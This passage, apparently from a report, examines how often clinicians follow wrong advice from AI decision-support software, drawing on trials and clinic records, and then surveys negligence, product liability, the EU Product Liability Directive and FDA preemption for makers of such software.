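wrong actions = error rate × *a* + (1 − error rate) × *r*

Because the program is right for 95 patients in 100, even a small *r* matters. Suppose a stern warning halves *a* to 35 per cent but also makes doctors replace 2 per cent of the right drugs with wrong ones. The total would be 3.65 per cent, slightly higher than before the warning.

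### Mistakes that fool both doctor and software

Cases that are hard for software are often hard for doctors too, so multiplying their error rates can understate how often both are wrong. If the software is wrong for 5 per cent of patients and an unaided doctor for 20 per cent, both are wrong for 1 per cent only if their mistakes are independent.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer from CORA, a language model that looks up medical texts and cites them. The doctors did worse on their own on the questions where CORA's answer needed correcting. The paper's counts imply that their first answers were wrong for 48 per cent of the questions that CORA got wrong, but for only 27 per cent of those it got right.

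Doctors can reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI assistant even when they can't see its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only about half of them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 56 per cent of the time if they could see its suggestion and 39 per cent of the time if they couldn't.

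Automation bias accounts only for the difference between these two figures, which is small enough here to be due to chance. But a maker that counts the doctor as a safeguard needs to use the full 56 per cent, because a doctor who would have made the same mistake alone can't catch it.

The acceptance rate also depends on what kind of mistakes the software makes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the antibiotic program makes two kinds:

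- For 4 patients in 100, it picks a drug on the patient's allergy list. Doctors follow 10 per cent of these picks.
- For 1 patient in 100, it picks a sensible-looking drug that the local bacteria resist. Doctors follow 90 per cent of these.

Overall, *a* is 26 per cent, and 1.3 patients in 100 get a wrong drug. If the maker then fixes the allergy fault, *a* rises to 90 per cent, even though the number of patients who get a wrong drug falls to 0.9 in 100. This happens because the remaining mistakes are harder to see, not because the doctors have become more careless. A figure for *a* from one version of the software may therefore be badly wrong for the next.

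Better software is still usually safer. If doctors already follow more than half of the wrong advice, halving the error rate will certainly reduce wrong actions, because the share of wrong advice they follow, *a*, cannot double.

Omissions are especially hard to catch, because a doctor can check and approve every item on the screen without noticing that one is missing. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of those errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test that the patient needed.

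### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice most directly by planting errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that did this. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

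Doctors with error-free suggestions named the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those with flawed suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 37 points. Doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

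The comparison group had correct advice, though, so automation bias does not explain all of this gap. Some doctors given wrong advice may have been misled by it, while others may have ignored it but missed a diagnosis that correct advice would have given them. A third group without AI could have separated the two effects.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 doctors to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and participants learned after each case whether they had chosen well. They accepted 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16 per cent of the right ones.

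On a seven-point scale, the participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones, but they often accepted the wrong ones anyway. A maker that surveys doctors about their trust in its product therefore learns little about *a*. The experiment was a pilot, and the researchers recruited participants from an online panel without verifying their professional credentials.

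If people behaved the same way with software that was wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, they would accept wrong advice in 2.5 cases out of 100 and reject right advice in nearly 16. But they would probably behave differently with software that was usually right. This is a weakness of any experiment in which the software is wrong so often.

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors abandoned a correct first answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA then gave a wrong one. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one of CORA's citations supported its answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no support.

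These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors also rated the citations after seeing the answer, so some may have rated a citation generously because they already found the answer convincing. Still, the result raises doubt about the US exemption, which depends on doctors being able to review the basis of a recommendation. A doctor can read the cited source, as these doctors did, and become more confident in a wrong answer.

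Older experiments had already found large effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

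The least experienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and 20 per cent when they were wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The suggestions were staged, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so these figures are a poor guide to practice.

Another 2023 experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, tested whether visual explanations of an AI's reasoning help clinicians when its recommendations are biased. The biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not remove the effect, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026).

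Some experiments found much less harm. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They reported a 7 per cent rate of automation bias, where an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI.

The figures are lower still in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted the mistake and became less accurate. Both terms of the formula were small, so only 0.2 per cent of readings went wrong in this way.

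### Wrong advice in working clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't doctors. In 2024 it added a button to its record system that sent a patient's notes to the language model GPT-4o and returned advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

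The reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8 per cent) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. In 67 of those cases (58 per cent), the clinician's final notes fully or partly reflected the recommendation. Together, these rates mean that clinicians acted on wrong advice in 4.6 per cent of consultations. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

The 58 per cent probably overstates the software's influence. Agweyu and colleagues later audited the cases that reviewers had marked as major safety concerns and found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as the software endorsing an unsuitable test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. In such a case, the problem is more that the clinician didn't get a useful second opinion than that they followed bad advice. The patient is still at risk, but teaching clinicians to be wary of the software wouldn't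 help.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Doctors who received the chatbot's assessments wrote notes that were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. But a few copied mistakes among many ordinary notes would be hard to detect this way, so the trial doesn't give a value for *a*.

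The table brings together the studies that come closest to measuring it.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, clinic records | Harmful advice fully or partly reflected in the final notes | 58% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion on the screen | 56% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Wrong recommendations that participants accepted | 50% |
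| Chanda and colleagues | Correct first answers that doctors abandoned after wrong advice | 35% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Wrong predictions that pathologists adopted and that made them less accurate | 10% |

The figures vary partly because the studies counted different things. The last two rows leave out mistakes the doctor would have made anyway, so their figures are lower than a plain count of agreement with the wrong advice would be. The tasks also differ. A pathologist with the tissue image on the screen can check a prediction more easily than a clinical officer can check a treatment plan. The maker of an antibiotic program can't simply use one of these figures, but none of them supports the assumption that doctors catch nearly all wrong advice.

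### Good advice that people ignore

In the Kenyan records, clinicians ignored useful advice far more often than they followed harmful advice. In 362 consultations, the clinician went ahead with a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the software. The software's advice led to a full or partial fix in only 118 of the 547 first drafts that raised a safety concern.

Clinicians at Penda said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't fit their setting, for example when it recommended drugs that weren't available. False alarms also reduce confidence. A nurse who has responded to six sepsis alerts and found no sepsis will probably be slower to respond to the seventh.

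Penda later replaced the button with advice that appeared automatically, including red alerts for serious problems. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Even though the alerts appeared automatically, clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases.

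Highly trained people may be especially reluctant to follow advice. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, reports that about 75 per cent of studies on the topic found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. It also reports that this tendency is strongest among experts. These findings are compatible with the research on automation bias, because the same doctor can wrongly dismiss one recommendation and wrongly accept the next. In the dermatology study, doctors whose first answer was wrong ignored a correct answer from CORA in 36 per cent of cases. Doctors gave up a right answer for a wrong one at about the same rate.

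Long use of AI can also weaken the skill people need to review its advice. Medical Economics mentions evidence of this among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested whether people who had classified tissue images with a biased AI would keep making its mistakes when they worked without it. Warning them about AI errors reduced this tendency. If skill declines over months of use, *a* will rise, and a study of doctors in their first week with a product will not detect the change.

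### Does advice improve care?

Patients can still be better off with the software when *a* is high. In the dermatology study, the doctors' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. In the Spanish simulation, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of consultations with AI and 62 per cent without it.

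*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit among 70 US doctors who diagnosed written cases. They scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the AI gave its opinion after theirs, and 85 per cent when it gave its opinion first. In an earlier trial with the same cases, ordinary access to GPT-4 had brought no significant improvement. The newer system was built to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and point out disagreements, so the tool's design seems to matter as well as the model behind it.

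Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 19 of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

Some of the best evidence on this comes from Penda's clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* praises the study as a rare test in working clinics but warns that unusually high error rates at the start may have inflated the reductions.

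The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured outcomes for 9,691 patients. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients, compared with 2.0 per cent of patients whose clinicians did not have AI. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, with a plausible range of 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The advice may have helped a little, but most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so even a trial this large could easily miss a small benefit.

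*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists working with an AI made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of the AI's responses. They seem to have caught most of them, but that figure excludes any they missed.

Better care with AI doesn't prove that doctors are catching its mistakes. If software is right 90 per cent of the time and a doctor alone is right 75 per cent, a doctor who copies every answer improves by 15 points even though *a* equals 1. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87 per cent, slightly but not significantly above the doctors who used it. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. These results support using the software, but give little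 reason to count the doctor as a risk control.

In a randomised study of 101 US doctors, Wu and colleagues found that AI improved the doctors' treatment plans, but that the doctors left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or the AI did. So the doctors knew things that the software had missed, as the case for lighter regulation assumes.

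### What helps people catch mistakes

When Rosbach and colleagues put pathologists under time pressure for some of their work, the pathologists followed wrong advice more closely, so their estimates were further off, but they did not abandon correct estimates more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests that the way the experiment simulated time pressure may partly explain why the frequency didn't rise. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians had a median of 11 minutes per consultation for both the patient and the software.

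A reviewer needs **independent information**, meaning evidence that doesn't share the software's mistake. Explanations often don't provide it because they come from the software itself. Chanda and colleagues point to earlier research in which citations raised people's trust in an AI's answers even when the citations were random. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. For the antibiotic program, a doctor gets much more independent evidence by examining the patient and asking about allergies than by rereading the record the program used.

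**Expertise.** In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that more training strongly protected radiology residents against automation bias, though only 20 residents took part. But even the most experienced mammogram readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Hospitals tend to give decision support to the staff who most need help, and those staff are the least able to check it.

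**Forming a view first.** A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the software's has something to compare it with. In a randomised experiment with trainee teachers (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*), forming a view first made them less likely to follow bad advice. The evidence from doctors is weaker. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between showing the AI's opinion first and showing it second, although doctors who saw it first scored better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

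One reason may be that the doctors also influenced the AI. When doctors went first, the system could usually read their answers before giving its own. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. To get two independent opinions, a hospital would have to keep the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both had finished. That would make mistakes easier to notice, but doctors could still accept wrong advice. The dermatologists all answered first, and they still gave up a third of their correct answers when CORA disagreed.

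### What a maker would have to measure

A maker that wants to count the doctor as a risk control first needs to know how often the software makes errors, including omissions, in the patients it is meant for, broken down by kind and severity. An average can hide the most serious errors, because doctors might catch nearly every unnecessarily strong antibiotic but miss most doses that are dangerous for patients with failing kidneys.

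It then needs *a* for each serious kind of error, measured with the intended users under realistic conditions. If the antibiotic program is for junior doctors on night shifts, a study of consultants in a quiet office doesn't answer the question. The errors should be ones the program makes, because doctors easily catch absurd mistakes a researcher has invented.

Such a study is feasible but would have to be fairly large. If 20 doctors each reviewed 100 simulated patients, and 5 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, the maker would observe 100 responses to wrong advice. If the doctors followed the wrong advice in 30 of those cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 40 per cent, and the range would be wider if a few careless doctors accounted for most of the failures. A cautious risk analysis would use 40 per cent or more.

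The maker also has to record how often doctors reject right recommendations and what they do instead. Otherwise, it could lower *a* with frightening warnings and report an improvement while patients got worse treatment. Comparing doctors with and without the software would show whether using it helps overall.

These measurements go out of date. The maker would have to repeat them after an update that changes the kinds of errors the software makes, after users have had months to get used to it, and after any change in how users respond to it, such as clicking a button instead of typing the order. A maker that can't afford this can still set *a* to 1 in its risk analysis and spend the money on making the software wrong less often.

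## When the maker of harmful advice is liable

If the antibiotic program recommends the wrong drug and a doctor orders it, the injured patient can seek compensation from the maker as well as the doctor or hospital. In *Who Is Accountable When Clinical AI Causes Patient Harm*, a post on a software company's blog, Wondrasek (2026) writes that the label "decision support only" helps vendors avoid both FDA regulation and product liability. The label can help with the FDA, but it is a much weaker defence against an injured patient's claim.

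### What the patient has to prove

A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the maker owed them a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. US lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

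B < P × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the antibiotic program serves 50,000 patients a year and recommends a drug on the patient's allergy list for 1 in 1,000 of them. Doctors catch 45 of these 50 mistakes, so 5 patients receive the drug. One of them suffers serious harm, which costs $500,000. If an automatic allergy check would cost the maker $50,000 a year and prevent that harm, leaving it out is careless. Without the doctors, the expected loss would be $5 million. The doctors' vigilance therefore reduces the value of the allergy check by 90%, but the maker still has to include it.

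Negligent misstatement covers careless statements, and courts developed it mainly for people who lose money, because ordinary negligence often doesn't cover purely financial losses. The claimant has to show that the speaker took responsibility for the statement and that relying on it was reasonable. A patient with a physical injury can usually sue for ordinary negligence instead, but the software's maker may still argue that it only gave advice and told doctors not to depend on that advice.

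Under strict product liability, the patient has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. US courts commonly find a design defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a safer design would have been worth its cost. The second test is close to Hand's formula, so strict liability under that test is close to liability for carelessness.

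For software that gives advice, the hardest question is often whether the thing that caused the harm was a product at all.

### A bank reference and a disclaimer

The leading English case on careless statements, *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, began when an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The agency's bank asked the client's bank, Heller, which replied that the client was creditworthy for its ordinary business. The client then went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000.

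In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. But Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency that had relied on a credit reference from the bank Heller, still lost. Heller had given the reference "without responsibility", so it had not taken on responsibility for what it said.

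This is the best precedent for an advice label, but it doesn't help much when the harm is physical. Since 1977, English law has prevented businesses from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence. For other losses, the exclusion has to be reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor use a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house, partly because the surveyor knew the buyer would probably rely on the valuation.

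Heller's disclaimer also differs from a typical advice label because Heller refused responsibility for the accuracy of its answer. A maker that says "the doctor decides" is describing who acts on the answer, and often promotes the accuracy of its software's answers in the same brochure.

### When information is a product

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The publisher, Putnam, had bought copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the book.

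The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected their claims. It held that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, since the threat of liability without fault could discourage people from publishing. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes. This second holding would do little to protect the maker of an antibiotic program, whose role is closer to that of the book's author than its publisher.

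The same court had twice treated aeronautical charts as products. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a 1964 plane crash near Las Vegas that killed all 29 people on board. Jeppesen's chart for the approach to the airport showed the route from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to use the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other 3. The chart's figures were correct, but the court upheld the finding that the chart was defective, because pilots rely on the drawings to convey information at a glance.

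In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a Jeppesen chart accurately reproduced a faulty US government landing procedure. An aircraft crashed in Alaska, killing its six crew members. Jeppesen argued that the government had made the mistake, but the court held that a manufacturer could be strictly liable for a chart that included it.

These cases suggest that decision support could be defective in two ways even if its maker invented no facts. It could display accurate results misleadingly, for example by showing last month's kidney test result as if it were today's. It could also apply a published guideline that contains a dangerous mistake.

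The Ninth Circuit explained the difference in *Winter* by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. A reader has to understand, judge and apply an idea, whereas a pilot uses a chart as an instrument while flying and has little chance to test it. The court suggested in passing that software that fails to produce the result for which it was designed might also be a product.

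The comparison isn't entirely convincing, because the mushroom hunters also used their book for a task and, like a pilot using a chart, had no safe way to test it. The argument about free expression is stronger. A court that imposed strict liability for a wrong description of a mushroom would find it hard not to extend that liability to writing about cookery, politics or religion. Strict liability for an error in a chart for one runway raises much less of that concern.

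The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar distinction in *VI v Krone* (C-65/20) in June 2021. An Austrian newspaper had printed advice to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction.

The Court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The advice was a service unrelated to the newspaper's physical properties or use. The ruling concerned only liability without fault, so national law could still allow a claim for carelessness.

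On these authorities, the antibiotic program resembles the chart more than the newspaper, because it uses one patient's data to produce an answer for a decision that a doctor is about to make. But the features that help a maker qualify for the US exemption also weaken the comparison with the chart. A program that ranks three drugs, summarises the studies and leaves the doctor to weigh them looks more like a reference book than a program that names a single drug does. The maker could therefore use the same design to argue that it sells information.

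### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles part of this argument by making software a product, however the maker supplies it. It therefore treats a hospital that uses the antibiotic program over the internet the same as one that installs it. The European Parliament confirms that the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products, although a substantial later update can make old software count as new.

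The directive also states that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A maker could argue from this that "give amoxicillin" is information. That argument looks weak, because the directive names AI systems as software and states that software can cause damage "through its execution". A program meant to choose antibiotics fails at its purpose when it chooses badly, whereas a newspaper with a wrong horseradish tip still works as a newspaper. But the directive doesn't define "information", so courts will have to decide where a program's content ends and its operation begins.

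Under Article 7, software that counts as a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its labelling and intended users, but also its reasonably foreseeable use. That can include misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. It seems equally foreseeable that a tired doctor will approve a recommendation without rereading the record, particularly given the many experiments on automation bias.

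The European Union specifies that warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". ISO 14971 follows the same logic by putting information for safety last in its order of risk controls. An advice label can still influence what people are entitled to expect, but it can't excuse recommending a drug on the patient's allergy list.

Under the directive, if a product is defective, a third party's acts or omissions that contribute to the damage shouldn't reduce the maker's liability to the patient. A doctor who fails to notice that the software recommended the wrong drug would normally be such a third party. Neither a contract term nor national law may exclude or cap the maker's liability to an injured person. How the maker and the hospital divide the compensation between themselves is a separate matter.

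A patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when only the maker understands the software. Two kinds of rule make this easier. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect in any of these situations, unless the maker proves otherwise:

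- the maker fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The European Union gives the example of a patient who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

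These rules give a maker a reason to measure *a*, the share of wrong recommendations that doctors follow. A maker that told its notified body that doctors would catch mistakes may later have to show a court its evidence for that claim. A record that *a* was 60 per cent would be embarrassing, but having no record could be worse if safety law required the maker to verify its risk controls.

Makers keep some defences. They aren't liable if the state of scientific knowledge at the time made it impossible to discover the defect, unless a member state has restricted that defence. They can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if it came from software updates under their control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. For example, if bacteria in a region became resistant to the drug the program usually recommends, a maker that could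 have updated the program would have trouble using this defence.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination on their own, so an applicant who is turned down for a job because of a faulty hiring score would need to claim under a different law.

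### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

US law has no equivalent national rule, so judges have to apply state product liability law. Courts developed much of that law for objects such as cars and chairs, and have only begun to apply it to AI.

The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company argued that its app was a service and that the conversations were protected speech.

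Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, Conway wrote, but an app that delivers them can be one. An earlier Florida ruling had treated Lyft's app as a product when a pedestrian claimed it had distracted a driver. Garcia complained about what the chatbots said, but also about their human-like mannerisms, the missing age checks and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content. Conway allowed the product claims "so far as" they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

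Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the free speech question open. The judge also did not find that the app was defective, since a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true when it considers a motion to dismiss.

Conway also let a claim proceed against Google for allegedly helping to build the app's underlying model. A company that supplies the model inside someone else's medical software could therefore face a claim. In the EU, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product.

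No appeals court reviewed this reasoning after a final judgment. AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant* reports that Character.AI and Google settled this case and four related ones in January 2026. SoftwareSeni, which published Wondrasek's post, describes the ruling as precedent regardless of the settlement, but other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may offer plaintiffs "false hope".

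Plaintiffs can also win without persuading a court that software is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court in that case was unwilling to extend product liability to social media. Likewise, a maker of medical software that convinced a court its software was not a product would still face the negligence claim.

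Many of the next rulings may come from California. In February 2026, the California Superior Court brought lawsuits against OpenAI from several counties into one proceeding (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases, most of which concern delusions, suicide or other psychological harm. In one of them, *Raine*, the plaintiffs argue under the consumer expectations test that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

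AI companies still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. In cases about a mass shooting, OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google argued in another suit that chatbots' "dynamic outputs" don't suit product liability. Google's argument has some force, because a court can examine a chart that is the same for every pilot for a defect, while a chatbot may give two patients different answers to the same question. But a manufacturer controls how it tests and limits a variable product, and those choices are the same for every user.

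Newer lawsuits over medical advice raise the problem more directly. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that its advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If the courts adopt Conway's distinction, these plaintiffs will have a stronger case if they identify a missing safeguard than if they argue only that the words were wrong.

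State governments have found a legal route that depends less on how a product is defined. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety. A company that calls its software trustworthy in advertisements and "advice only" in its terms could face the same kind of accusation.

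### When FDA review blocks a lawsuit

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Most claims over injuries from medical products arise under state law, so preemption can end a patient's case before any court considers whether the product was safe.

A 1976 federal statute prevents states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. The US Supreme Court treats duties under state negligence and product liability law as state requirements. The maker's protection from lawsuits under those laws therefore depends on whether the FDA has imposed specific requirements on the device, which in turn depends on how the device reached the market.

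In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding review, premarket approval, after which a maker needs the agency's permission to make changes that affect safety. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's claims that the design and labelling were unsafe, because a verdict for the patient would in effect have required a different catheter. Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

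The Court had reached the opposite result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker that failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) route because it was similar to an existing device. The agency had not required any particular design, so the patient's claims could proceed.

The De Novo route, for new types of device with low to moderate risk, lies between these two. The FDA may set special controls for the device type, such as particular tests or warnings. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on this route, but an older appeals court case, *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), suggests that a specific control could bar some claims. The FDA had prescribed the substance of tampon warnings about toxic shock syndrome, and the court barred a claim that a compliant warning was inadequate.

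| Status of the software | Federal requirements specific to it | State claims over its safety |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | The approved design, labelling and manufacturing | Mostly barred, unless the maker broke a federal requirement |
| De Novo | Any special controls for that type of device | Mostly possible, but a detailed control may bar a claim on the same point |
| 510(k) clearance | Usually none that fix the design | Generally possible |
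| Device under enforcement discretion | Usually none | Generally possible |
| Exempt decision support | None, because it isn't a device | Possible |

Exempt software lacks the shield because the 1976 statute protects only devices, and only from state requirements that conflict with or add to federal ones. A maker might still argue that Congress meant to free this software from all safety requirements, including state ones. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) makes that argument difficult, because it shows that a federal decision not to regulate something doesn't necessarily bar state claims over harm it causes. The US Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards on boats, but the Supreme Court let a state claim over a missing guard proceed.

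Wondrasek writes that preemption can block product claims if an AI tool is "FDA-regulated". This is broadly right for devices with premarket approval but misleading for those that take the 510(k) route, as most AI devices do. If the antibiotic program were regulated, it would probably go through the 510(k) or De Novo route. Its maker would therefore give up little protection from lawsuits by choosing the exemption, which provides none itself.

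A patient can still sue the maker of an exempt tool, but Wondrasek also points out that winning may be harder because there is no regulatory baseline for adequate testing. The patient has no FDA file to compare with the maker's conduct and cannot point to a required test that the maker skipped. An expert witness can suggest what a careful maker would have done, but the maker can hire an expert who disagrees.

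### Two wrong antibiotics

Consider two patients whose doctors follow the program's recommendation. The first receives a penicillin, although the record lists a severe penicillin allergy. The second receives a sensible-looking drug that the local bacteria resist, and her pneumonia gets worse.

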